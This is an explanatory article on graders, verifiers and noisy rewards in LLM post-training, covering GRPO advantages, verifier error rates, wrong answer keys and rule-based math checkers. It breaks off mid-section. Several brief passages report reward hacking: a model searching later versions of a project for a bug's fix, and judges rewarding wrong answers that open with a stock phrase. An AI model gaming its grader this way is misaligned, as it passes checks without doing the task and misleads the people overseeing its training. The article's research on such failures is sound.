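# The evaluation bottleneck in post-training: building graders, test harnesses and preference data

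## What post-training needs from a grader

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Post-training is all the training after that, which teaches the model to follow instructions, solve mathematics problems or repair software. Pretraining needs nobody to judge the model's output, because the text already contains the correct next token. Post-training often has no such built-in answer. For example, a request to explain a tax form has thousands of acceptable replies and many more bad ones, and something outside the model has to tell the good from the bad.

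A *grader* is anything that assigns a score to a model's attempt at a task. It may be ten lines of code that compare two numbers, or a suite of software tests. It may also be a *model judge*, a second language model that scores the attempt, often against a *rubric* (a written list of weighted criteria). Some researchers now think that building graders, and the tasks and software around them, limits progress more than the training itself does.

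### Three kinds of post-training

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on training with small budgets, divides post-training into three kinds. One teaches a model form, one teaches it taste using scores from a learned judge, and one trains it using a program that checks its outputs.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches form. The model imitates example answers, and training makes each token of each example more probable. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) expresses the common training methods as one formula, in which they differ mainly in where the outputs come from and how much weight each output gets. For SFT the weight is always 1, so a poor example counts as much as a good one. Someone therefore has to judge quality before training starts, when choosing which examples to include.

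Preference optimisation starts with a person or a model comparing two answers to the same prompt and recording which is better. Developers can then use these comparisons to train a *reward model*, which gives any output a numerical score, and use reinforcement learning to train the language model to score well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the comparisons come from people. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also relies on the comparisons to judge quality, but trains the language model on them directly, without a separate reward model.

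Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses tasks whose results a *verifier* can check. A verifier is a grader that marks each result correct or incorrect, and this verdict serves as the reward. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses a very simple verifier that returns 1 if the model's final answer is equivalent to the reference answer and −1 otherwise. Its developers chose this over a reward model to avoid *reward hacking*, where a model gets a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. In RLVR the model learns from its own attempts, so the grader has to score new outputs repeatedly during training.

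### One step of GRPO

Much current RLVR uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call it the workhorse of the field. Shao and colleagues introduced it as a less computationally demanding form of an older method, proximal policy optimization, which typically trains a second model of about the same size to estimate how well an attempt is likely to score. Instead of using a second model, GRPO has the language model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt's score with the average.

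A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, including any tool use. To begin a GRPO step, the training code samples a group of G rollouts of one task, and the grader scores each one. The code then computes each rollout's *advantage* by subtracting the group's mean score μ from the rollout's score r and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation σ.

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here σ is the population standard deviation of the scores. When the grader gives one score per rollout, every token in the rollout gets that rollout's advantage. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely, and advantages further from zero cause stronger changes. A clipping rule limits how much the update can gain by changing any one token's probability, and the original version adds a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

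Suppose the task is to add up the first 20 odd numbers, for which the reference answer is 400. Four rollouts end in 400, 420, 361 and 441 (one model run added even numbers, one stopped a term early, one went a term too far). The verifier returns 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. The correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. With other numbers of correct rollouts the same arithmetic gives:

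| Correct rollouts out of four | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a correct rollout | Advantage of a wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none present |

The particular numbers the verifier returns make no difference. Scores of 1 and −1, as in *DAPO*, lead to the same advantages as scores of 1 and 0. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the advantage as the value of a rollout relative to its peers on the same prompt. GRPO uses a grader's scores only to determine which attempts at a task were better than the others, and by how much.

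A group with identical scores therefore contributes nothing to the learning signal, whether all four rollouts were right or all four were wrong. The model has still produced four rollouts, and the grader has still checked them. Every score equals the mean, so every numerator in the formula is zero. The denominator is also zero, but training code treats the result as zero.

Bay and Yearick proved a more exact version of this. If k of the G rollouts are correct, the task's contribution to the update is

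g = σ (s₊ − s₋), with σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

where s₊ is the average direction of change that would make the correct rollouts more probable, and s₋ the same for the wrong ones. So the direction of learning runs from wrong towards right, and the standard deviation sets its strength: at its largest for an even split, zero for a unanimous group. The formula leaves out clipping and the drift penalty.

Unanimous groups, in which the rollouts are all right or all wrong, are common. If a model solves a task with probability p, a group of G rollouts is unanimous with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. With eight rollouts, that is under 1% for a task the model solves half the time, but about 66% for a task it solves one time in twenty. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the overall share at 44% for groups of eight. *DAPO* samples extra tasks and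 discards unanimous groups until the batch is full. This filter was the last of five changes, and with it the model's score on AIME 2024 (a competition for strong high-school mathematicians) rose from 42% to 50%.

The division by σ is more contested than the subtraction of the mean. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies a difficulty bias in it. A group of answers that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong has a small σ, so dividing by it enlarges the advantages and gives the easiest and hardest questions extra weight. A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by σ. Bay and Yearick calculate that, for Big-Math, the division raises the share of the training signal that falls on extreme problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. Neither version gets any training signal from a group in which every answer receives the same reward.

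Post-training requires many grades. Each batch in *DAPO* had 512 tasks with 16 rollouts each, which required 8,192 grades, not counting those for the groups that the filter discarded. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 rollouts for each question.

### Environments, harnesses and errors

Grading a sum with a known answer takes little more than a verifier, but other tasks need more. For a 2026 article in a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, Chris Barber and JS Denain interviewed or corresponded with 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that sell training tasks. One task they describe is to fix a bug in a software project so that a set of failing tests passes. The *environment* is the files, software and permitted actions the model has to work with. Here it includes the project as it stood at a certain date, an operating system and some tools for editing and running code.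 The *test harness* is the code that sets up the environment, runs the attempt, runs the tests afterwards and records the result. Some people call a single container with one task an environment, while others use the word for a whole collection.

A verifier can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a wrong answer that it accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. A *false negative* is a right answer that it rejects, and the false negative rate is the share of right answers it rejects. If the verifier in the example above had accepted 420, that rollout's advantage would have gone from −0.58 to +1.00. If it had rejected the one correct answer because the model spelled out "four hundred", every rollout in the group would have received the same reward.

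The source of a grading error affects how hard it is to fix. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, distinguish a wrong reference (a mistaken answer key, or software tests that cover too little) from a faulty comparison between a good reference and the model's answer. They think that ordinary engineering can often fix faulty comparisons, but that wrong references are harder to eliminate because someone has to produce correct ones in very large numbers.

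### Reward, selection and release

Besides using grades as rewards, teams use them to select data or checkpoints and to decide whether a model is fit to release. A grader that suits one of these purposes may be useless for another.

When a grade is used as a reward, it changes the model's weights. The grader has to be automatic and fast to handle the volumes above. It also has to stay reliable during training, because training reinforces whatever scores well, including attempts that score well by mistake. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. One gave the example of a model that looks through later versions of a software project to find a bug's fix.

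Selection demands less of the grader. A team can let a model attempt many tasks and use the successful rollouts as examples for SFT. This takes only one good rollout per task, whereas GRPO needs several with different scores, so SFT can be more practical when good rollouts are easy to get but a reliable grader is not. Teams also select among checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and among training recipes. A measurement for this purpose is a *development evaluation*. It supplies no reward, and teams compare candidates by their average over a whole set of tasks, so individual wrong verdicts do little harm unless they favour one candidate over another. Random variation between runs does more harm, and *DAPO* reports the average of 32 runs on its AIME test set to get a stable number.

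A release decision needs few grades, and experts can take days over each one. But the result has to hold for tasks that weren't used in training and for user requests that nobody can list in advance. In practice, teams use the same kinds of scores for selection and for release. Lambert's lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, from the course that accompanies his textbook, describes every training decision, from the data mix to which checkpoint ships, as resting on benchmark scores. Laboratories also use the same environments for reinforcement learning, benchmarking and producing SFT examples, though an employee of one company that builds environments put demand for training at 10 to 20 times the demand for benchmarks. If a team reuses its reward grader for the release decision, a high score may only show that training has fitted the model to that grader.

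### The claim that evaluation is the bottleneck

Checking a solution and finding one can take very different amounts of work. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), gives sudoku as an example. Solving a hard grid means trying many candidates against the constraints, but a few lines of code can immediately confirm that every row, column and box of a finished grid contains each digit once. With a new diet, checking is the harder part. Anyone can propose in a second that people should eat only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether this is good for the general population would take years.

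Wei generalizes this asymmetry into what he calls verifier's law, which holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that make a task easy to verify: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict closely tracks the solution's real quality (low noise), and the score can rank many solutions to the same problem. The diet fails at least on speed, and probably on noise too, since people differ and few would stick to it. The finished sudoku lacks only a graded score, and Wei notes that averaging right-or-wrong verdicts over many examples can make up for this. As support for the law, he points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI systems had solved most of them by the time he wrote. He explains that a task with these properties allows a great many training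 updates, each with a lot of signal.

The important part of Wei's argument for people who build graders is that work done in advance can make a task easier to verify. An answer key makes it trivial to check a solution to a competition math problem that would be hard to check from scratch. Similarly, running a good set of tests is faster and less tedious than reading someone else's code for errors. Wei even equates the ability to verify solutions with the ability to create an environment for reinforcement learning.

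Shunyu Yao's essay *The Second Half* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. Yao argues that for decades the hard, prestigious work in AI was inventing training methods, and benchmarks were an afterthought. The field then found a recipe that works across many kinds of task: pretraining on language, large amounts of data and computation, and models that reason before they act. A new method aimed at one task might now gain 5%, while the next general model gains 30% without aiming at it. The remaining work is to decide what to train for and how to measure it, so "evaluation becomes more important than training". Yao wants more than harder exams, because systems have passed exams without much effect on the economy. He suspects that tests differ from real work in basic ways. For example, they usually leave out the person the system is supposed to help, and they treat every task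 as a fresh start, whereas an employee would get to know the job.

Barber and Denain, writing for themselves rather than for Epoch AI as a whole, make the most practical version of the claim. They say that creating tasks and environments "has become a key bottleneck" for scaling up what models can do. They argue that without varied, good-quality tasks, a laboratory that uses more computation for reinforcement learning risks wasting much of it. The people they interviewed said that finding experts who can write tasks is less difficult than supervising a growing number of them and continuing to check that the tasks are sound.

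Wei's claim is about which tasks can supply a reward at all, Yao's is mostly about measurement and the choice of goals, and Barber and Denain's is about production. One could accept any of these claims and doubt the others. But all four writers predict that a team will get less and less from extra computation or a better training algorithm if it keeps its graders and tasks as they are, and that it will get further with its current algorithm if it improves them.

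## How accurate a grader has to be

Every grader makes mistakes, and how many a team can accept depends on whether they are random or follow a pattern. A model can still learn from a verifier when a large share of its verdicts are wrong at random, only more slowly. It takes far fewer mistakes to do harm when they follow a pattern, because the model can learn that pattern.

### A model of grading errors

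Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, treat a verifier as a noisy channel between the truth and the reward. Each rollout has a true reward R*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training code can't see R*. It sees only the verifier's verdict R, also 1 or 0. Two numbers describe the channel: the false positive rate ρ₀ and the false negative rate ρ₁. A right answer earns a reward with probability 1 − ρ₁, and a wrong answer earns one with probability ρ₀. One line covers both cases:

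E[R | R*] = (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁) R* + ρ₀

The left side is the average verdict on answers whose true reward is R*. Cai and colleagues use ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2 in most of their experiments with artificial noise. Right answers then score 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1, so the gap between them is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect verifier.

The model assumes that the grader's chance of making a mistake depends only on whether the answer is right. Under this assumption, every wrong answer is equally likely to be accepted, whatever its wording or the question.

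### Correcting for known error rates

If a team knows both error rates, it can run the equation backwards. It subtracts ρ₀ from each verdict and divides by the gap:

R̂ = (R − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

Cai and colleagues call this the backward correction. With the rates above, an accepted answer gets 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. A right answer then averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and a wrong answer averages 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0, the same as with a perfect verifier. However, the correction widens the gap between individual rewards, which makes the updates more erratic. If the two error rates added up to 0.9, the rewards for an accepted and a rejected answer would differ by 10.

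The forward correction needs only the false negative rate, ρ₁. It multiplies each rollout's contribution to the update by ρ₁ if the verifier accepted the answer and by ρ₁ − 1 if it didn't. In the example, these weights are +0.2 and −0.8. They average 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for right answers and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7 for wrong ones. On average, the model therefore learns only by moving away from wrong answers. That is enough, because the probabilities of all answers add up to one, so making wrong answers less likely makes right answers more likely.

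Neither correction has any effect in ordinary GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. This cancels any constant added to all the scores and any positive factor that multiplies them. The backward correction only shifts and scales the scores in this way, and the forward weight, R + ρ₁ − 1, is the verdict plus a constant. If one answer in a group of four is accepted, its advantage is +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58, with either correction or with none.

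Cai and colleagues show this in an appendix and work around it. They use the corrected number in place of GRPO's advantage and don't divide by the current group's standard deviation. For the backward correction, they subtract from each corrected reward the average of the others in its group, but they subtract no group average for the forward correction.

In the simplest policy-gradient method, adding a constant to all rewards doesn't change the average update. So if the verifier's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, the forward weights and the raw verdicts both push the model, on average, in the same direction as a perfect verifier would, and that direction needs no correction. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the directions match, but say the weights still matter in practice because of clipping, the drift penalty and the limited size of each batch.

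### Learning, drifting and getting worse

The factor 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁ is an old statistic called Youden's index, or J. It equals the true positive rate (the share of right answers the grader accepts) minus the false positive rate:

J = TPR − FPR

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use it to ask whether a noisy verifier changes only the speed of learning or also where the model ends up. Right answers earn TPR on average and wrong ones earn FPR, so the difference between them is J. Subtracting the group mean leaves the difference alone, and dividing by the standard deviation σ turns it into J/σ. If p is the probability that the model answers a given question wrongly and η is the learning rate, p changes in the simplest version of their model as

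dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p² (1 − p)²

Everything on the right except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J decides whether wrong answers become rarer or more common. If J is above zero, they become rarer and the model improves. If J is zero, as with a grader that accepts half of everything, the model drifts without improving. If J is below zero, the grader favours wrong answers and the model gets worse.

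To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. They took the verdicts of a test suite as the truth and flipped them at random at chosen rates. The starting model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first try. After two passes through the training data, averaged over five runs, the results were:

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved | Change in points |
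|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% | −12.6 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |

The sign of J predicted the outcome well, and even a verifier that rejected 70% of right answers helped. The claim about speed has weaker support. Rad and colleagues estimate that at J = 0.5 a model needs roughly twice as many steps to make the same progress, but eventually reaches the same level. But their runs stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy ones were still behind, and they say they can't tell where the curves would have ended. They also left out the drift penalty. According to their theory, the penalty would stop a model from collapsing completely when J is negative, but the model would still end up worse than the reference copy.

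Two verifiers with the same J can give different results. In the two runs at J = 0.3, the verifier that never accepted a wrong answer did better than the one that never rejected a right one. The equation suggests that this is because J is divided by σ, so a smaller σ gives a stronger push. On a problem the model solves 13% of the time, σ is about 0.19 with the strict verifier, which rewards few answers, and about 0.44 with the lenient one. The strict verifier loses some of this advantage with groups of eight, because many groups contain no accepted answer. The theory predicts the opposite order late in training, when most answers are right.

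### When right answers are rare

Suppose a model solves a hard task in 3% of rollouts. The verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones, so J is 0.88. Out of 10,000 rollouts, 300 are right and the verifier accepts 270 of them. It also accepts 194 of the 9,700 wrong ones, so only 58% of the 464 rewarded rollouts are correct.

The verifier is no less accurate than it would be on an easy task, but there are so many more wrong answers that it accepts about as many of them as right answers, despite accepting a much smaller share. The table compares this verifier with two other invented ones: a strict checker that accepts 70% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones, and a lenient judge that accepts 98% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones.

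| Grader | J | Rewarded rollouts that are right, at a 50% pass rate | At 10% | At 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 90% of right, 2% of wrong | 0.88 | 98% | 83% | 58% |
| Strict checker: 70% and 1% | 0.69 | 99% | 89% | 68% |
| Lenient judge: 98% and 25% | 0.73 | 80% | 30% | 11% |

By J alone, the lenient judge is slightly better than the strict checker. On tasks that the model solves half the time, it would learn at about the same speed from either, since J/σ is 1.5 for the judge and 1.4 for the checker. At a 3% pass rate, J/σ is 1.6 for the judge and 4.0 for the checker, and nine out of ten of the judge's rewards go to wrong answers. A team choosing between two graders needs to know both error rates for each grader and the model's pass rate on the tasks it plans to use. On hard tasks, the team should worry about false positives first. To make 90% of the rewards correct in the first example,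 the false positive rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.3%.

### Scattered errors and shared patterns

When 42% of a model's rewards are for wrong answers, whether it can still learn much depends on which wrong answers are rewarded.

If the 194 mistakes are scattered, each kind of wrong answer is rewarded one time in 50, while right answers are rewarded nine times in ten. With a large group, GRPO gives right answers an average advantage of about +4.06 and wrong answers about −0.13. A wrong answer that is rewarded by mistake is pushed up strongly, but thousands of similar answers are pushed down. The mistakes add variation to the updates, which slows training, but they cancel out on average.

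Now suppose that all 194 share a feature that the verifier always accepts, such as an opening phrase. The false positive rate is still 2% and J is still 0.88, but these answers now always earn a reward, so their advantage is +4.53, higher than that of right answers. Training makes both kinds of answer more common, but it reinforces the answers with the phrase more strongly. Once half of all wrong answers contain the phrase, the false positive rate is about 50% and J is about 0.4. J measured before training describes only the answers the model gave at that time. Such a phrase is plausible, since Cai and colleagues cite work in which model judges accepted many wrong answers because they began with "Let's solve this problem step by step".

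In Cai and colleagues' analysis, the average update has two parts when the verifier's errors depend on more than whether an answer is correct. The first is the update from the simple noise model. The second is the covariance between the verifier's mistakes and the features of the text that training can make more or less likely, which is zero if the mistakes are scattered at random. If superficial features of an answer predict the verdict well, the researchers advise fixing the verifier as well as correcting the reward.

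Some patterns of error are harmless, such as a checker rejecting 12/36 because the answer key has 1/3, which will teach the model to simplify fractions. Cai and colleagues tested a similar pattern on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, using an artificial verifier that accepted 20% of wrong answers. It rejected 5% of right answers in safe formats and 45% in risky ones, such as decimals. A fixed rule decided each case, so the same solution always got the same verdict. Without correction, the model's average over six mathematics benchmarks fell from 20.3% to 17.6%. It rose to 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward correction.

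The uncorrected result is hard to reconcile with *Rate or Fate?*. J was 0.75 for safe formats and 0.35 for risky ones, so the model should have improved slowly, but it got worse. A positive J evidently doesn't guarantee progress in a real training run. Neither paper explains the discrepancy, and their models, tasks and training settings differed.

### Training on wrong answer keys

A wrong answer key causes completely systematic errors. If the key gives the sum of the first 20 odd numbers as 361 instead of 400, a grader that compares answers perfectly will always reject the right answer and reward stopping one term early. The true positive rate on this question is zero, so J is negative if the model ever produces 361. If the model never does, J is zero and the question only wastes computation.

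*Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Rulin Shao and colleagues, seemed to show that even this hardly matters. According to Zhu and Kang, it reported that on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a model trained entirely on incorrect labels came within 5% of the same model trained on correct ones. The suggested explanation was that training mostly brings out ways of reasoning the model learned in pretraining, so the labels add little.

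The labels were answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had given to problems in DeepScaleR, a public collection, and that a checker had marked as wrong. Zhu and Kang looked at a random sample of 20 and found that eight were right. In some of these cases, the problem had several valid answers and the key contained only one. In others, the checker had failed to recognise the same answer in a different format.

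They then cleaned the whole set in four steps:

1. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each problem, given the problem and the original key.
2. A rule-based program compared each supposedly wrong label with this longer list.
3. GPT-5 judged whether labels that still looked wrong were in fact equivalent to a valid answer.
4. People inspected 100 random cases, added the judge's mistakes to its instructions and repeated the process on a new sample. The last sample of 100 contained no mistakes, which puts the judge's error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence.

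GPT-5 Pro might have invented some valid answers, but that could only have removed truly wrong labels from the set, without putting correct ones back in. The process removed 16.4% of the labels and left 12,769 problems with wrong ones. That share is well below the 40% in the first sample, and chance would not usually produce so large a gap with 20 cases. It still means that about one label in six had been training the model on correct answers.

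With the cleaned set, wrong labels reduced accuracy more. Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and groups of 16. Accuracy was 9.0% lower than with correct labels on MATH-500, 10.0% lower on problems from AIME and 8.5% lower on those from AMC, an easier competition. The model did no better than one rewarded for putting any answer in a box. It beat the untrained model when each had one attempt per problem, but solved fewer problems when each had several.

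During training, the model also earned 149% more reward on the wrong labels than on correct ones. The wrong labels came from its own mistakes, so it already tended to produce them, and each reward made it more confident in an error. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop. Training on random whole numbers as labels was even more damaging, leaving the model 6.7% to 27.8% below where it had started. A model rarely matches a random number, but when one rollout in 16 does, that rollout's advantage is +3.87, which may partly explain the damage.

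The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5% when one label in ten was wrong to 9.8% when all were. Zhu and Kang conclude that no level of noise is safe. The results support this, but they also show that a few wrong labels do little harm. The word "destructive" in their title fits the random labels and the fully wrong set much better than it fits 10% errors.

The results support part of *Spurious Rewards*. Rewarding the model for boxing an answer improved its first attempts, even though that reward carries no information about mathematics. Some of the gain from RLVR on this model therefore comes from bringing out abilities it already had. But the claim that wrong labels are nearly as good as right ones doesn't hold up.

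### Errors in a real data set

Artificial noise may be more or less harmful than human mistakes, so Zhu and Kang also studied BIRD, a widely used data set for turning English questions into database queries. They drew 600 training examples at random. One researcher proposed a correction to each faulty example, another checked it, and a third stepped in when they disagreed. They corrected 372 examples, or 62%.

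Researchers trained five open models, with between 32 billion and 685 billion parameters, on the original 600 examples and on a corrected version. A query earned a reward of 1 if it returned the same result from the database as the reference query. They then tested the models on 498 questions, 161 of which others had already corrected, because errors in the test could have hidden the difference. The models trained on the original examples were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones.

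This experiment is more relevant to most teams than the one with fully wrong labels, because the 600 original examples came from a data set that many people had used without correcting it. The corrected set was small enough for a few people to check by hand, and it produced a larger gain than most algorithm changes do.

### Do the corrections work?

Zhu and Kang tried to recover the loss with better algorithms. They trained on a mathematics set with 50% wrong labels, using plain GRPO and five other methods, including DAPO, Dr. GRPO and the forward correction, to which they gave the true noise rate. None of the five beat plain GRPO by more than 2% on every benchmark, and all ended 3.1% to 7.3% below plain GRPO trained with correct labels. On the database task, the forward correction left models 5.1% to 16.3% behind those trained on corrected examples, and for one model it was clearly worse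 than using no correction.

Cai and colleagues report the opposite. They kept a rule-based checker as the main source of reward and estimated its false negative rate during training. At each step, they sent 10% of the rejected answers to TinyV, a small language model that acts as a second verifier. If the checker accepts 400 of 1,000 answers and TinyV overturns 12 of the 60 rejections it checks, then an estimated 120 of all 600 rejected answers are correct. The estimated false negative rate is 120 / (120 + 400), or 23%. The method assumes that all the answers the checker accepts are correct and that TinyV is right when it overturns a rejection.

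| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Checker with TinyV appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The correction added 1.4 to 2.4 points over the plain checker, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. Overturning the rejections without the correction lowered the average for three of the four models, which is odd if false negatives were the main problem. The forward correction, as Cai and colleagues describe it, also drops the comparison with the group's mean, so some of the gain may come from that change and not from knowing the error rate.

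The two groups tested different kinds of error. Cai and colleagues corrected for a checker that sometimes rejects right answers. Such a checker still rewards most right answers to a given question, so a single error rate describes the problem fairly well. Zhu and Kang used wrong answer keys. When half the keys are wrong, half the questions train the model towards wrong answers. An average error rate doesn't show which questions these are, and raising or lowering all the weights together leaves their keys wrong.

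The same difference explains why some earlier work found RLVR so robust. Zhu and Kang describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which a model still improved a great deal with up to 40% of its rewards flipped at random. Flipping 40% of verdicts in both directions leaves J at 0.2, so *Rate or Fate?* would predict learning there too. Zhu and Kang object that the errors of rule-based verifiers aren't random, because a rule makes the same mistake every time it is applied to the same answer.

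The correction may also have failed for a technical reason. Zhu and Kang report that all their mathematics runs, including the one with the forward correction, used GRPO's usual way of computing advantages. If they applied the correction before GRPO's normalisation, it cancelled out and they were testing plain GRPO. They don't specify the order. Repeating the experiment with the correction applied after the normalisation would settle this, though it wouldn't supply the missing answers.

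The source of the errors therefore matters more to a team than the choice of algorithm. A team can tolerate a checker that rejects some right answers at random, and may gain a point or two by correcting for it. If the references are wrong, the evidence so far favours fixing them.

### Choosing tasks of the right difficulty

The accuracy a grader needs also depends on which tasks a team trains on, because grading errors matter more when right answers are rare. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. One suggested a mix in which the model solves some tasks 0% of the time, some 5% and some 30%, since tasks out of reach at first can become learnable as the model improves. That advice also included dropping a task once the model succeeds on about 70% of attempts.

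The lower limit on pass rate exists because a group of rollouts provides no training signal unless at least one succeeds. At a pass rate of 3%, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%, with 16 rollouts, about 86% with 64, and about 98% with 128. A team that can run only 16 rollouts per task would get no signal from most groups at that pass rate, so the sensible minimum depends on group size.

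Tasks near the minimum are slow to learn from even without noise. In *Rate or Fate?*, the speed of learning without noise is proportional to [p(1 − p)]^1.5, which is highest when the model is right half the time. At a pass rate of 3%, the speed is about 4% of this maximum. At 70% it is still about 77%, so a task dropped at that point could still teach the model more. Dropping it makes sense only if the same computation will do more good on harder tasks.

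False negatives are another reason to retire easy tasks. If the model always solves a task but the verifier rejects 10% of correct answers, 81% of groups of 16 answers will contain at least one rejected answer. Training on each of these groups pushes the model away from a correct answer. When only one of the 16 is rejected, its advantage is −3.87.

At the other end, false positives can make an impossible task look hard but solvable. If a faulty description makes a task impossible and the verifier accepts 2% of wrong answers, the task will show a pass rate of 2%. With 64 rollouts, the verifier has a 73% chance of accepting at least one. The task then meets the usual minimum, and every reward is for a wrong answer. One founder of a company that builds environments said a task with a pass rate of zero may be infeasible unless another person has solved it without seeing the answer. The same check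 is worth making on tasks with a pass rate of 2% or 3%, unless the team knows its verifier accepts far fewer wrong answers than that.

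## Checking short answers in mathematics and science

Many tasks in mathematics and science end in a short answer, such as a number, a formula or a set, and come with an answer key. The verifier only has to decide whether the model's answer means the same as the key. Fixed rules do this quickly and rarely accept a wrong answer, but they reject many right answers written in a form the rules don't cover. A language model used as the verifier accepts more of the right answers, but also some that are wrong or even empty.

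### How a rule-based verifier works

Suppose the answer key has 12.5 and a model ends a page of working with the fraction 25/2. A typical rule-based verifier handles this in four steps:

1. It extracts the final answer. The prompt usually tells the model to put this answer in a box, using a command from the typesetting language LaTeX. The program looks for that command and ignores the working.
2. It normalises both answers by removing spaces, dollar signs and other marks that don't affect the meaning.
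3. It tests whether the answers are equivalent. It compares the text first, then converts both answers to numbers and checks whether they agree within a small tolerance. If that fails, it uses computer algebra to find out whether the two expressions are equal.
4. It returns 1 if any of these tests succeeds and 0 otherwise.

Here the text differs, but both answers convert to 12.5, so the verdict is 1.

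Small differences in formatting can make a checker reject a correct answer. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning. Four widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers, counting only the forms that each one is supposed to handle. Two settings of the same library, Math-Verify, gave different results on 49.9% of them. With the library's default setting, 93.0% of the failures came from spaces and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer. Xin's program added stray full stops more often than real models do, so these are not the error rates a team would see in training. A team that looks for such failures can fix most of them in an afternoon.

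Xin also found that rules can accept wrong answers. One checker treated two numbers as equal if they differed by no more than 0.01%, so it accepted answers that were off by one only when the key was 10,000 or more. On a counting problem with the answer 12,376, it would reward 12,375. Comparing whole numbers exactly avoids this.

Other failures are harder to fix with rules. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, and Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, give examples of right answers that rules can miss:

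| Answer key | Model's answer | What the checker would need |
|---|---|---|
| π/4 | 45° | Conversion between radians and degrees |
| 3 hours | 180 minutes | Conversion between units |
| C(n, 4), the number of ways to choose 4 things from n | n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24 | The formula behind the notation |
| 1 ± √19 | 1 + √19, 1 − √19 | A way to compare one expression with a list |

Whether two answers are equivalent sometimes depends on the question. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) gives the example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π, which are equivalent if the question allows rounding and different if it asks for an exact value. Rules that compare only the two answers can't determine which case applies.

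A problem may also have too many valid solutions to list, such as when it asks for any arrangement of objects that meets certain conditions. For such problems in combinatorics, *ComBench* (2026) uses a program to test the model's arrangement against the conditions instead of comparing it with a reference answer. The program can also be wrong, so ComBench's developers check whether it tests the same claim as the original problem.

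### How many right answers the rules reject

To measure these errors on ordinary model output, Huang and colleagues took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics collections and gathered two model answers to each, for 8,000 examples in total. GPT-4o labelled each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the answer key. Two people also labelled 1,000 examples, and their agreement with GPT-4o was high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement).

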